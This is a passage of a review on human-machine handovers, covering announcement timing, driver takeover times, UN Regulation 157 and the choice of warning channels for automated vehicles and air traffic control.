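Announcing an action beforehand lets the operator predict what the machine will do and check whether it does it, while a message afterwards can only confirm or explain. In the helping-hands and pointer experiments, a cue a few seconds before the movement worked better than one after it. In the pointer experiment, it also worked better than a cue 30 seconds ahead. The best time to announce an action may therefore be a few seconds beforehand, though nobody in these experiments was supervising a machine.

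*Exploring the time window for causal inference* (2020) gives some indirect support for giving information early. People moved a hand out and back, and saw a cursor during only one half of the movement. They combined what they saw with what they felt more strongly when the cursor was visible on the way out, before the endpoint they had to judge. Evidence that the hand was moving the cursor seems to have more influence when it comes early. But a cursor that follows one's own hand is very different from a message about an autopilot.

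If the operator can veto the action, the message has to leave enough time for a veto:

lead time ≥ time to notice + time to read + time to judge + time to respond

Suppose a pilot needs 1 second to notice the message "Right turn, heading 120", 1 second to read it, 3 seconds to check it against the traffic display and 1 second to press the veto button. The message has to appear at least 6 seconds before the turn. A designer would have to measure the real times, including those of slow pilots.

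Very early notice has a cost too, because the system may change its plan. If it revises its plans at random, *r* times per second on average, the chance that an announcement made *t* seconds ahead still holds when the action is due is

e^(−r × t)

With one revision a minute, about 90% of announcements made 6 seconds ahead would remain correct, but only about 61% of those made 30 seconds ahead would. Operators would probably learn to ignore the earlier announcements because they would be wrong so often. A display can still list a distant turn as provisional, as long as it announces the turn again shortly before the turn starts.

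Some actions are too urgent to announce first. A car that detects a child in the road should brake immediately and give the reason afterwards. The message should be in the past tense ("Braked for pedestrian") so that the driver doesn't expect more braking. Messages after an action are also useful when operators can't easily see whether the machine has finished ("Heading 120 reached").

### The delay between a command and its effect

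An operator who chooses or approves an action has to wait for the machine to carry it out. Vuorre (2017) describes the experience of agency as very sensitive to the delay between a bodily action and its effect, and Ruess (2017) notes that people more often perceive an effect as their own when it comes sooner. In the experiment where students steered a dot, they likewise felt less in control when it responded after a delay, even if they did well.

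An airliner can't turn the instant a pilot presses a button, but the button can light up at once and the display can show "Turn starts in 3 seconds." The press then has an immediate effect, and the pilot knows when to expect the turn. These experiments didn't test acknowledgments, so it is uncertain how much this would help the pilot feel in control. An acknowledgment is still useful because a pilot who sees no response may press again and cancel the command.

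Whether an outcome matches what people expect may matter more than exactly when it occurs. In *What over When in causal agency*, Bonnet, Masson and Desantis (2022) showed people a stimulus before or after an action that they or someone else performed. The stimulus was either consistent or inconsistent with the action. People judged either whether the two were simultaneous or whether the action had caused the stimulus. They were more likely to judge that the action had caused the stimulus when the two were consistent, even if the stimulus had come first. Consistency did not affect their judgments of simultaneity.

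Bonnet and colleagues conclude that people weigh timing together with other cues when they judge causes, and that a predicted outcome can override the order of events. This suggests that announcing the right action matters more than timing the announcement to a fraction of a second. The experiment varied the timing of the outcome and had no announcements, so it doesn't show that an announcement works as well after an action as before it. People also can't sensibly judge simultaneity unless events are close together, so the result doesn't justify giving a message several seconds late.

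People's assumptions about causes may also distort the order in which they experience events, according to research reported by Dolan (2022) in *Psychologists uncover a novel perceptual illusion*. This needn't contradict Bonnet and colleagues, who varied whether an outcome was consistent with an action and asked about simultaneity. But this possible distortion is a reason to check the system's log as well as the operator's memory when investigating whether a warning came before a maneuver.

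### From the request to stable control

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone when the car sounds an alarm for a takeover because of roadworks. The driver has to hear the alarm, look up and understand what is happening, decide whether to brake or change lanes, put the phone down, move hands and feet to the controls, and then brake or steer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, call these stages perception, processing, response selection, motor readiness and action. The stages can overlap, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still looking for the closed lane.

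Researchers can record when the driver first looks at the road, puts their hands on the wheel and makes a deliberate input. They often count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers. It defines takeover time as ending at the driver's first deliberate input, because some experiments suggest that the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between situations. Drivers may grab the wheel almost by reflex, before they understand why they need it.

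Even the first input is only the start of the driver's work. The driver still has to find a gap, change lanes and steady the car. Liang and colleagues call the time left for this the *takeover buffer*:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

With a time budget of 7 seconds, a driver who first steers after 3 seconds has 4 seconds to get out of the closed lane.

### How long drivers take

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, still a useful starting point, covers 129 experiments published from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because participants faced very different demands. In one experiment with an average of 0.87 seconds, they only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown.

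Comparing conditions within the same experiments shows more clearly what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
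| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation are each based on five or fewer studies. Many experiments also had each person take over several times, so practice may have shortened the response times reported across the literature. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months will probably respond more slowly than someone who took over ten minutes ago.

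Only five of the 129 experiments used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, and calculate an average time of just 1.14 seconds. Ordinary drivers may be slower, since the people in those cars may have been watching the road for faults. But the result shows that a figure from one setting can be badly wrong in another.

One review found no agreement on how much time to give drivers to take over. Researchers have most often used 7 seconds for distracted drivers, but the times they recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of the 11 experiments tabulated in the review, the recommended time was the longest one tested or longer. Those experiments can show that a shorter time was too short, but not that the recommended time was long enough.

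### Why drivers respond more slowly when they have more time

A longer time budget adds more than a second to the takeover time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time can check the mirrors, adjust the seat and look at the traffic before steering, while one about to hit something steers or brakes at once.

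Drivers usually spend only a small part of the extra time before their first input. Experiments by Gold and colleagues (2013), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024), all in the review, illustrate this:

| Experiment | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
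| | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

In the last experiment, drivers with a 15-second budget responded about a second later than those with 3 seconds, but they had 11 more seconds to maneuver. This is why drivers who respond more slowly often control the car better. In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who were short of time or under a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A designer who tries to minimize takeover time could therefore make handovers more dangerous. In two other experiments in the review, however, longer budgets barely slowed drivers' responses.

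Liang and colleagues suggest that handovers improve as drivers get more time to take over, then gradually get worse. They expect safety to stay high after the peak and the decline to come mainly from inefficiency and a worse experience for the driver. Drivers might also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, which would be unsafe.

The rising side of the curve has much better support than the falling side. Liang and colleagues drew the curve from their reading of the literature and did not fit it to data. In one experiment they cite, older people preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. If there is a peak, it may come much later for some drivers than for others.

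### Why the average is a poor guide

Some drivers take much longer than most to take over, and they are the most likely to crash. The average takeover time doesn't show how slow they are.

Suppose that takeover times have a mean *m* of 3 seconds and a standard deviation *s* of 1.5 seconds, and that they follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The parameters of that bell curve are

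σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

The time within which 99% of drivers respond is the 99th percentile. For a bell curve, this lies 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so

T₉₉ = e^(μ + 2.326σ) ≈ 8.05 seconds

At 120 km/h, a car covers 33.3 meters a second:

distance = 33.3 × 8.05 ≈ 270 meters

A budget equal to the mean of 3 seconds would be too short for about 41% of drivers, who would not yet have made a deliberate input. Even with the common 7-second budget, about 2% would still not have started when the car reached the obstacle.

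Distributions with the same average can also have very different tails. If drivers take 3 seconds on average, the 99th percentile would be about 6.1 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second and about 10.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A designer who knows only the average can't tell how large the time budget needs to be.

The lognormal shape is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their 520 averages better than an ordinary bell curve did, but individual drivers' times may not be distributed like averages from different experiments. They warn that their data can't establish what time budget is safe, because crashes may depend on extremely rare delays, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep.

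Experiments can also make drivers look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported average leaves out anyone who doesn't respond before the collision. Under the assumptions above, leaving out everyone slower than 5 seconds would lower the average from 3 seconds to about 2.65 seconds. This could account for part of the difference in average response times between short and long time budgets.

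Some drivers won't respond however long the car waits. If *q* is the share of such drivers and *B* is the budget, the share who miss the deadline is

q + (1 − q) × P(T > B)

Suppose *q* is 0.5% and all other drivers follow the assumed distribution. With 10 seconds' notice, about 0.77% of drivers miss the deadline. Doubling the notice to 20 seconds reduces this only to 0.5%. The car needs a safe way to stop by itself for drivers who still miss the deadline.

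### Adapting the budget to the driver

A fixed time budget has to suit both an alert driver on an empty road and a distracted one in heavy traffic. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposes setting the budget by predicting how long the driver will need in the current situation and adding a buffer.

In a simulator study, 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h to avoid a crash site, always with 7 seconds' notice. The researchers varied the traffic and how much the driver had to remember in a side task from one takeover to the next. Everyone avoided a collision, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, came closer to colliding and felt less safe.

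Handovers went best when drivers had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds left after responding. Because everyone had 7 seconds in total, only drivers who responded within 1 to 2 seconds had that much time left. They may therefore have done better because they were more skilled, or because that takeover was easier. The experiment also couldn't show whether a buffer of 8 or 10 seconds would have been better still. To test the effect of the buffer itself, the researchers would have to vary the total time.

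After each takeover, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than 7 seconds. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule for the time budget *B*, given a predicted takeover time *T*:

B = T + 6.35 seconds, if T is at most 3 seconds

B = T + 5.30 seconds, if T is more than 3 seconds

The time budgets from this rule came modestly closer to what drivers wanted than the fixed 7 seconds did, with an average error about 13% smaller. However, the comparison seems to have used the same drivers whose preferences produced the rule, and no one in the study drove with the adaptive budgets.

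The rule can also give slower drivers less notice. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4. A smoother formula, such as Liang and colleagues' own straight-line fit to the drivers' preferences (0.86 × T + 6.14), would avoid this by always giving slower drivers more time.

A prediction can also be wrong. Underestimating the time a driver needs is much more dangerous than overestimating it, so it would be safer to start from the slow end of the predicted range. Liang and colleagues' review cites an experiment in which 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a set rate. Adding those 4 seconds to the 99th percentile in the example gives a time budget of about 12 seconds, in which a car travels 400 meters at 120 km/h.

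The car also needs good information about its driver. According to the review, pedal and steering sensors and traffic information are well tested for predicting takeover times. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are promising, but they can fail in poor light or when their view is obstructed. Wearable heart-rate sensors are more susceptible to movement and noise.

A car can't warn its driver of something it hasn't detected, however well it predicts the driver's response. If it can detect the roadworks only 270 meters ahead, the driver has 8 seconds at 120 km/h or 12 seconds at 80 km/h. Driving more slowly when the detection range is short may therefore help more than predicting the driver's response better. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles to give drivers the time they need.

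### Warning the driver twice

Another approach is to prepare the driver with a two-stage warning. The first signal announces that a handover is coming but requires no immediate action, and the takeover request follows some seconds later.

The interval between warnings affects how drivers respond. Liang and colleagues' simulator paper summarizes an experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the meta-analysis. With 7 seconds between the warnings, drivers had enough time to understand the situation, performed well and were satisfied. With 9 seconds, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. So an early warning may lose its effect if nothing seems to happen next.

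The two-minute notice of roadworks suggested earlier probably comes too soon to serve as this preparatory signal. It gives the driver time to finish an email or choose a place to pause a film, but many drivers will then go back to what they were doing. The car could add a short "Get ready to drive" message about 7 seconds before the takeover request. If the driver has 10 seconds to take over after the request, the message has to come 17 seconds before the roadworks, which is about 570 meters at 120 km/h. The car can give this message for roadworks on its map, but not for a sudden camera failure.

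Two-stage warnings also make takeover times harder to compare. If a driver gets ready after the preparatory signal but timing starts only at the request, the takeover time will look very short. A similar problem arises when a hazard comes into view some seconds before the request. Zhang and colleagues left such experiments out of their meta-analysis because they couldn't tell whether drivers were responding to the hazard or to the request. A fair comparison with a single warning would measure both times from the earliest signal and also compare how people drove afterwards.

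Designers should also count how often no takeover request follows the preparatory signal. If the car often gets past the roadworks without the driver's help, drivers may stop preparing when they hear the signal.

### What the UN rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways and similar roads. The 2023 version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and requires it to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, without giving one number for every case. The main steps are:

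| Time since the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The car keeps driving, and its built-in displays stop showing films or other entertainment |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The car escalates the warning |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't responded, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" |
| During the maneuver | The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, and the driver can still take over |
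| After stopping | The system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until the next engine start |

After requesting a handover, the car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself, but the driver may reach a hazard sooner. When the car detects an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings, it must make the request immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk maneuver at once.

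The rule is stricter for planned events, such as the exit where the driver has to leave the motorway. The request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver never responds. The maneuver should normally slow the car by no more than 4 meters per second squared. If a car keeps its speed *v* for 10 seconds and then brakes at that rate, it needs

distance = 10v + v² / (2 × 4)

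At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 meters in the 10 seconds before it brakes and another 139 meters while braking, so it needs 472 meters and about 18 seconds to stop. With gentler braking, the takeover request has to come even earlier.

The regulation also covers drivers who are unlikely to respond. The car must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't confirm at least two signs within 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and within another 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over. A sleeping driver should therefore trigger a request, and if necessary a stop, long before the car reaches its exit.

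In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 185, a separate regulation for automated driving systems in general, along with 92 amendments to adapt existing rules to these systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A May 2026 proposal to amend Regulation 157 would clarify the safety wording and require manufacturers to report critical incidents (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that further amendments, on cars that can use the system in several territories, go to a vote in March 2027. None of these subjects concerns the 4-second or 10-second limits.

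These rules make a late response less dangerous than it is in most experiments. In the simulator study of adaptive budgets, the 7 seconds were the time left before the car would reach the crash site. A car that meets Regulation 157 must keep driving after the request and then stop by itself. Under the assumed distribution of takeover times, about one responsive driver in 370 would not have made a deliberate input within 10 seconds, but most of these late drivers could still take over while the car was slowing down.

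But stopping is not always safe. The car must choose the stopping place with the least risk in the circumstances. It may be able to reach the hard shoulder if it can change lanes by itself, but otherwise it may have to stop in its own lane on a motorway, with traffic coming up behind. Designers should therefore give drivers enough notice that they rarely need this fallback, even though the rules require the car to have it.

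## Sight, sound or touch: choosing the channel

A timely warning only helps if the operator notices it. A driver watching a film on a phone may overlook a dashboard symbol for several seconds but will probably hear a chime straight away. However, a chime can't convey that the right lane is closed. Most handovers therefore need more than one channel, and the designer has to decide what information each should convey.

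| Channel | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Text and graphics | Carry detail, show where things are and stay available for a second look | Reach only someone who is looking |
| Tones | Reach someone looking away, and take no time to read | Carry little detail, and other sounds can drown them out |
| Speech | Reaches someone looking away, and can give a reason or an instruction | Takes time to hear, and is gone once spoken |
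| Vibration | Reaches someone looking away, even in a noisy cabin | Works only in contact with the body, and people can tell only a few patterns apart |

### Competition between the senses

The best channel also depends on what the operator is already doing. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several limited pools of mental capacity, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. Sight, hearing and touch use partly separate pools. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) applies the theory to drivers who play a phone game while the car drives itself. The game already occupies their eyes and ears, so a vibration should interfere with it less than a picture or a sound.

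Using a different sense doesn't always avoid interference, because the theory also separates language from spatial information. If you read a book while listening to the news, you will follow both less well, even though one uses your eyes and the other your ears. A spoken takeover request could therefore interfere with an email the driver is reading. A tone or vibration would probably interfere less.

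### Alarms that go unheard

A pilot whose eyes are busy can miss an alarm, because the senses are not fully separate. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were preoccupied with a burnt-out landing-gear light and did not react to an alarm before the aircraft crashed in the Everglades. Researchers call it *inattentional deafness* when someone absorbed in a task fails to notice a clearly audible sound.

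Dehais, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *EEG-engagement index and auditory alarm misperception*, looked for it in real flight. Four pilots flew a light aircraft for about an hour, with an instructor beside them, and pressed a button whenever they heard a chirp. Half of the 230 chirps came during simple navigation and half during demanding exercises, such as simulated engine failures. The pilots missed 12.5 chirps on average, and about 71% of these came during the demanding exercises:

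demanding exercises: 0.71 × 12.5 / 115 ≈ 8% missed

simple navigation: 0.29 × 12.5 / 115 ≈ 3% missed

Four pilots are too few to establish a rate, and some of them may have heard a chirp but been too busy to press the button. A real alarm is also much rarer than a chirp every 10 to 15 seconds. Pilots would expect it less, which could make it easier to miss, but it would matter more to them.

The missed chirps suggest that sight and hearing share some attention after all. If so, a designer could make alarms easier to hear by making the visual work easier. Air traffic control is a good place to test this, because controllers watch large radar screens while they listen to pilots and, increasingly, alerts.

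### Visual notifications that leave attention for sounds

*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) compared five ways of marking an aircraft on a radar screen. Thirty air traffic control specialists, mostly engineers, guided one aircraft along a route and clicked on others when the system marked them. Colored text, even when it blinked, worked less well than movement, and people sometimes missed it. They never missed an aircraft marked by a pulsing box, by circles closing in on it or by a darkened background. The circles and the darkened background made them worse at guiding their own aircraft, but the box, made of four yellow chevrons that moved outward, did not.

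*The neuroergonomic evaluation of human machine interface design in air traffic control* (Giraudet, Imbert and colleagues, 2015) then tested whether the chevrons also left more attention for sounds. One group of 18 students saw the blinking text that controllers already used, and another group of 18 saw the chevrons as well. Both groups also had to press a button when they heard a rare, high tone. Students with the chevrons noticed 99.8% of the marked aircraft, against 95.7% for the others. When the task sped up, only the group without the chevrons got worse.

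Giraudet and colleagues also measured a brain response to the tones that shrinks when people's attention is elsewhere. It averaged 3.41 microvolts in the group with the chevrons and 1.87 in the other group. When the students only had to listen, it averaged 4.57 across both groups. The researchers think the better visual design freed attention for the tones.

This is plausible but not certain. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many tones they detected, even at the faster pace (96.5% against 93.3%). The difference in brain response was barely significant (p = 0.048), and each student used only one design, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the experiment gives designers a reason to test visual and audible warnings together, because a visual warning that works well in silence may leave operators too busy to hear an alarm.

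### Vibration as a takeover request

Operators can feel a vibration without looking or listening. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, compared how fast drivers responded to takeover requests they felt, saw or heard, and to combinations of these. Drivers generally responded faster to requests they felt than to ones they saw. The advantage was clearest when they were also doing a visual task, as multiple resource theory predicts. Adding a visual or auditory signal to the vibration could make their responses faster still.

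Drivers often responded faster to a vibration in their hands than to one in the seat. But a vibrating steering wheel can't alert drivers who aren't touching it, and drivers holding a phone usually aren't touching the wheel. The phone could vibrate instead, but the driver might mistake this for a text message. The seat seems the safer default because the driver is always in contact with it.

A seat can also show direction. Pandey describes experiments by Telpaz and colleagues in which vibrations in the seat showed where other vehicles were approaching from behind. With these vibrations, drivers checked their mirrors more systematically after a takeover request and reacted faster when they had to change lanes immediately. But in another experiment, drivers touched the wheel and steered sooner after a plain vibration than after one that moved across the seat to show a direction. A designer could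 use a plain vibration for the request and show the direction separately.

The meta-analysis covers only response times, not how well people drove afterwards.

### Using two channels at once

A second channel gives the operator another chance to notice a signal. Suppose an operator misses 10% of tones and 10% of vibrations. If the misses were independent, the operator would miss both 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

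But the same cause, such as an absorbing task, can make someone miss both. Suppose the operator is deeply absorbed 20% of the time and then misses each signal with a probability of 40%. The rest of the time, the probability is 2.5%. The overall rates are then

missing one given signal: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10%

missing both: 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² ≈ 3.3%

The second channel still prevents two thirds of the misses, but operators miss both signals about three times as often as the simple calculation predicts. Designers should therefore measure how often busy operators miss both.

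Using more channels doesn't always make people react faster. In a lane-departure experiment that Pandey describes, drivers reacted faster to a vibrating seat alone than to the seat and a sound together, although they trusted the combination more. *Assessing the Effects of Modalities of Takeover Request* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that adding a visual warning to a sound made no difference by itself. The combination reduced the risk of a collision or of crossing into another lane only when drivers had 7 seconds' notice instead of 5. Drivers may need the extra time to use the visual warning. But the researchers tested many measures and combinations of conditions, so this finding could also be due to chance.

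### Where to put the visual message

A head-up display projects information onto the windshield, so that drivers can read it while looking at the road. A systematic review of 51 studies associated these displays with takeover times that were 14.8% shorter. It associated takeover alerts with times that were 64.7% shorter. For a driver who would otherwise take 3 seconds, this would mean

with a head-up display: 3 × (1 − 0.148) ≈ 2.6 seconds

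with an alert: 3 × (1 − 0.647) ≈ 1.1 seconds

The first percentage compares takeovers with and without a head-up display, and the second compares takeovers with and without an alert. The second therefore shows the value of alerting drivers at all, but it doesn't show that sound is better than vibration or that an alert can replace a good display.

Both figures come from a meta-regression, a statistical comparison of results from different studies. Studies with head-up displays may also have used easier traffic or less absorbing tasks, and the analysis can correct for such differences only in part. In the same review, urgent requests went with takeover times 36.7% longer, the opposite of what one would expect, which is a reason for caution about its other estimates. Shorter takeover times also went with harder braking and steering and with moderately more crashes, so even a real reduction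 in takeover time might not make driving safer.

*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairer comparison because the same 29 people used both displays. They did tasks on a tablet in a driving simulator. A visual warning appeared 7 seconds before a collision, either on a simulated head-up display or on a screen to the right of the steering wheel, and drivers took over by pressing a button.

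They missed 3 of the 116 requests on the head-up display and 15 of the 116 on the other screen. When they did respond, the averages were close, at 2.59 and 2.78 seconds. If each missed request counts as 7 seconds, the averages become

head-up display: (113 × 2.59 + 3 × 7) / 116 ≈ 2.7 seconds

other screen: (101 × 2.78 + 15 × 7) / 116 ≈ 3.3 seconds

The advantage of the head-up display grows from about 7% to about 19%. Most of its benefit came from drivers noticing more requests, which an average of successful responses doesn't show. Drivers still missed some requests on both displays, even though they knew warnings would come, so a visual warning shouldn't be the only alert.

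### Adapting the request to the driver

Gomaa and colleagues asked whether a car should choose the display to suit the driver and the situation. They identified two groups of drivers from their eye movements. The 14 who looked at the road for longer responded equally fast to both displays. The 15 who concentrated more on the tablet were slower to respond to the screen beside the wheel and missed 12 of the requests shown there. The two groups overlapped considerably, so a car might often put a driver in the wrong one.

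These results only weakly support adapting the display. The head-up display helped one group and did not harm the other, so the car could use it for everyone.

The researchers also propose adapting to the surroundings, for instance by using the lower screen for hazards in simple environments. But in their experiment the head-up display was significantly faster in those environments. "Simple" also meant slow city streets in this experiment but quiet country roads in their second study, which gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice. No participant drove with an adaptive system in either study.

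A car that adapts its requests also has to detect what the driver is doing, and it will sometimes get this wrong. It seems safer to keep the main alert the same and adapt only any extra alerts. For example, the car could always sound a tone and vibrate the seat, and also show the request on whichever screen the driver is using.

### Vibrations and smells as messages

Pandey tested whether vibrations could also tell drivers what lies ahead. 134 students played *Fruit Ninja*, a phone game, while a simulated car drove itself. Half of them wore two small vibrating devices on one arm and had learned five vibration patterns, which stood for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. Each vibration came 25 seconds before the event. In each group, about half of the students answered questions about the events during the drive, while the simulation was paused,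 and the rest answered them only after the drive.

Students who received the vibrations identified 4.33 of the five events on average, against 3.25 for the others. They looked up 36 times, compared with 134 for the others, and played the game about as well. Most did not find the vibrations disruptive.

But the vibrations had already given participants the answers. The experiment shows that people can learn and remember a small code, not that they know what is happening around the car. Over 16 minutes of driving, participants looked up about twice a minute instead of eight times, so they could have missed any hazard that the vibrations didn't signal. The experiment included no takeover requests, so it also leaves open whether the vibrations would have helped them drive.

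A warning could also use smell, which would leave sight, hearing and touch free. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before a beep signalled them to take over. In some drives, the system also prompted an experimenter to release a peppermint scent, either at the same time as the beep or 3 seconds before it.

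People took over after 2.12 seconds on average with the early scent, 3.18 seconds with the simultaneous scent and 3.78 seconds with the beep alone. Only two of the eight people in the early condition reported smelling anything, compared with eight of the 13 in the simultaneous condition, so it is doubtful that the scent caused the faster responses. Technical problems also reduced the 54 planned trials to 33, and the average for the early scent comes from just six takeovers. Wang and colleagues treat the results as ideas for further research.

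Smell is a poor channel for a takeover request because the designer can't control exactly when a scent reaches the driver, and the scent lingers. The researchers had to air the room for at least five minutes after each drive with scent.

### Choosing and checking the signals

The designer should start with what the operator is likely to be doing when the signal comes. The following choices are reasonable starting points, though nobody has tested them as a set:

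| Operator's current task | Alert | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a film | Seat vibration and a tone, with the film's sound off | Short text on the film screen, then on the windshield |
| Talking on the phone | Seat vibration and a tone | Symbol or short text instead of speech |
| Watching a radar screen | Movement around the aircraft concerned, with a tone if it is urgent | Text next to that aircraft |
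| Flying by hand under heavy workload | Tone and vibration, with less important alarms silenced | Symbol where the pilot is already looking |

One part of a takeover signal can alert the operator while another informs them. The alert has to be fast and hard to miss, but it doesn't need to explain anything. The information can be visual because the alert has already made the operator look, and it stays available for them to check again. At roadworks, for example, the seat could vibrate and a tone could sound while the windshield shows "Take over. Move left."

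A handover also needs a signal that the system uses for nothing else. Suppose a car gives 100 other signals, such as seat-belt reminders, for every takeover request. The driver recognizes 98% of the requests but mistakes 2% of the other signals for one. The share of apparent requests that are real is then

0.98 / (0.98 + 100 × 0.02) ≈ 33%

Two out of three apparent takeover requests would be false, and the driver would soon learn to check before reacting. Designers can keep takeover requests distinct by reserving a combination of channels for them. Pandey limited messages about road conditions to touch partly because takeover requests usually combine several channels.

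To check for *confusion*, the designer can play all the signals in random order while operators do their usual tasks, and record what the operators think each one means. The participants should include people who are new to the system. Two of Pandey's vibration patterns felt very different to Pandey and to most of the pilot testers, many of whom had experience with such devices. But some students mixed them up, and students did worse on questions about roadworks, which one of these patterns announced. Having many signals may itself be a problem. *Busy and confused?*, an experiment with 60 people in a simulated aviation task, cites earlier evidence suggesting that a high mental load and a large number of different alerts can each impair attention to sounds.

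*Masking* occurs when one signal hides another. Designers should test the takeover request with loud music, radio traffic, a rough road and every other alarm that could sound at the same time. On Air France flight 447, another alarm was sounding for much of the time before the continuous stall warning began. If two alarms can occur together, the system needs a rule for which one to silence.

Annoyance matters because people may switch off a signal they dislike. Pandey cites research in which warnings that used more channels seemed more urgent and more annoying, although the effect on annoyance was smaller. The added urgency justifies the annoyance for a rare takeover request but not for a message that comes several times an hour, so routine messages should use a single channel. A short simulator session can't show how annoying a signal becomes with repetition, so the designer also needs to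 check, after some weeks of ordinary use, how many people have turned it off.

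## Keeping the operator active between handovers

A driver can see, hear and feel a takeover request and still respond too late. A driver who has watched a car drive itself faultlessly for half an hour may expect it to handle the next problem too, and a clearer message won't necessarily change that expectation. Designers therefore also try to give operators something to do while the automation is working.

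### Looking, understanding and acting

Operators can be engaged in three ways. They can look at the road or the instruments, understand what is happening and whether they need to step in, and act by making decisions or moving the controls. These usually go together, but a driver can stare at an obstacle without realizing that the car won't brake for it, or hold the steering wheel without steering.

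Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, separated the three in a test-track experiment. Their 106 participants all worked for Volvo, though not on automated driving. Each supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The driver then had about three seconds to react, although the object had also been visible earlier, from a bend 14 seconds before their own car reached it.

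The first 30 drivers got brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself for this group.

With the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. These drivers got reminders when they looked away from the road for too long, and the reminders brought their eyes back to it. Sixty of the drivers were also told in training that the car could not detect objects on the road, and half of them got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

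| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Written manual, attention reminders | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training, attention reminders | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | 30 | 9 (30%) |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object. The five in the first row were looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. Seven of the nine in the last row had their hands on the wheel.

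Victor and colleagues blame the collisions on a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. "I thought that the car would brake or stop," one driver said. Drivers who hit the object rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided it. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced some of them more than the training did.

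The explanation is convincing, with some reservations. The drivers reported their trust only after the event, so the collision may have influenced their answers. Some drivers also said that hitting something on a test track probably wasn't dangerous. Attention still mattered. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who hit the object glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided it.

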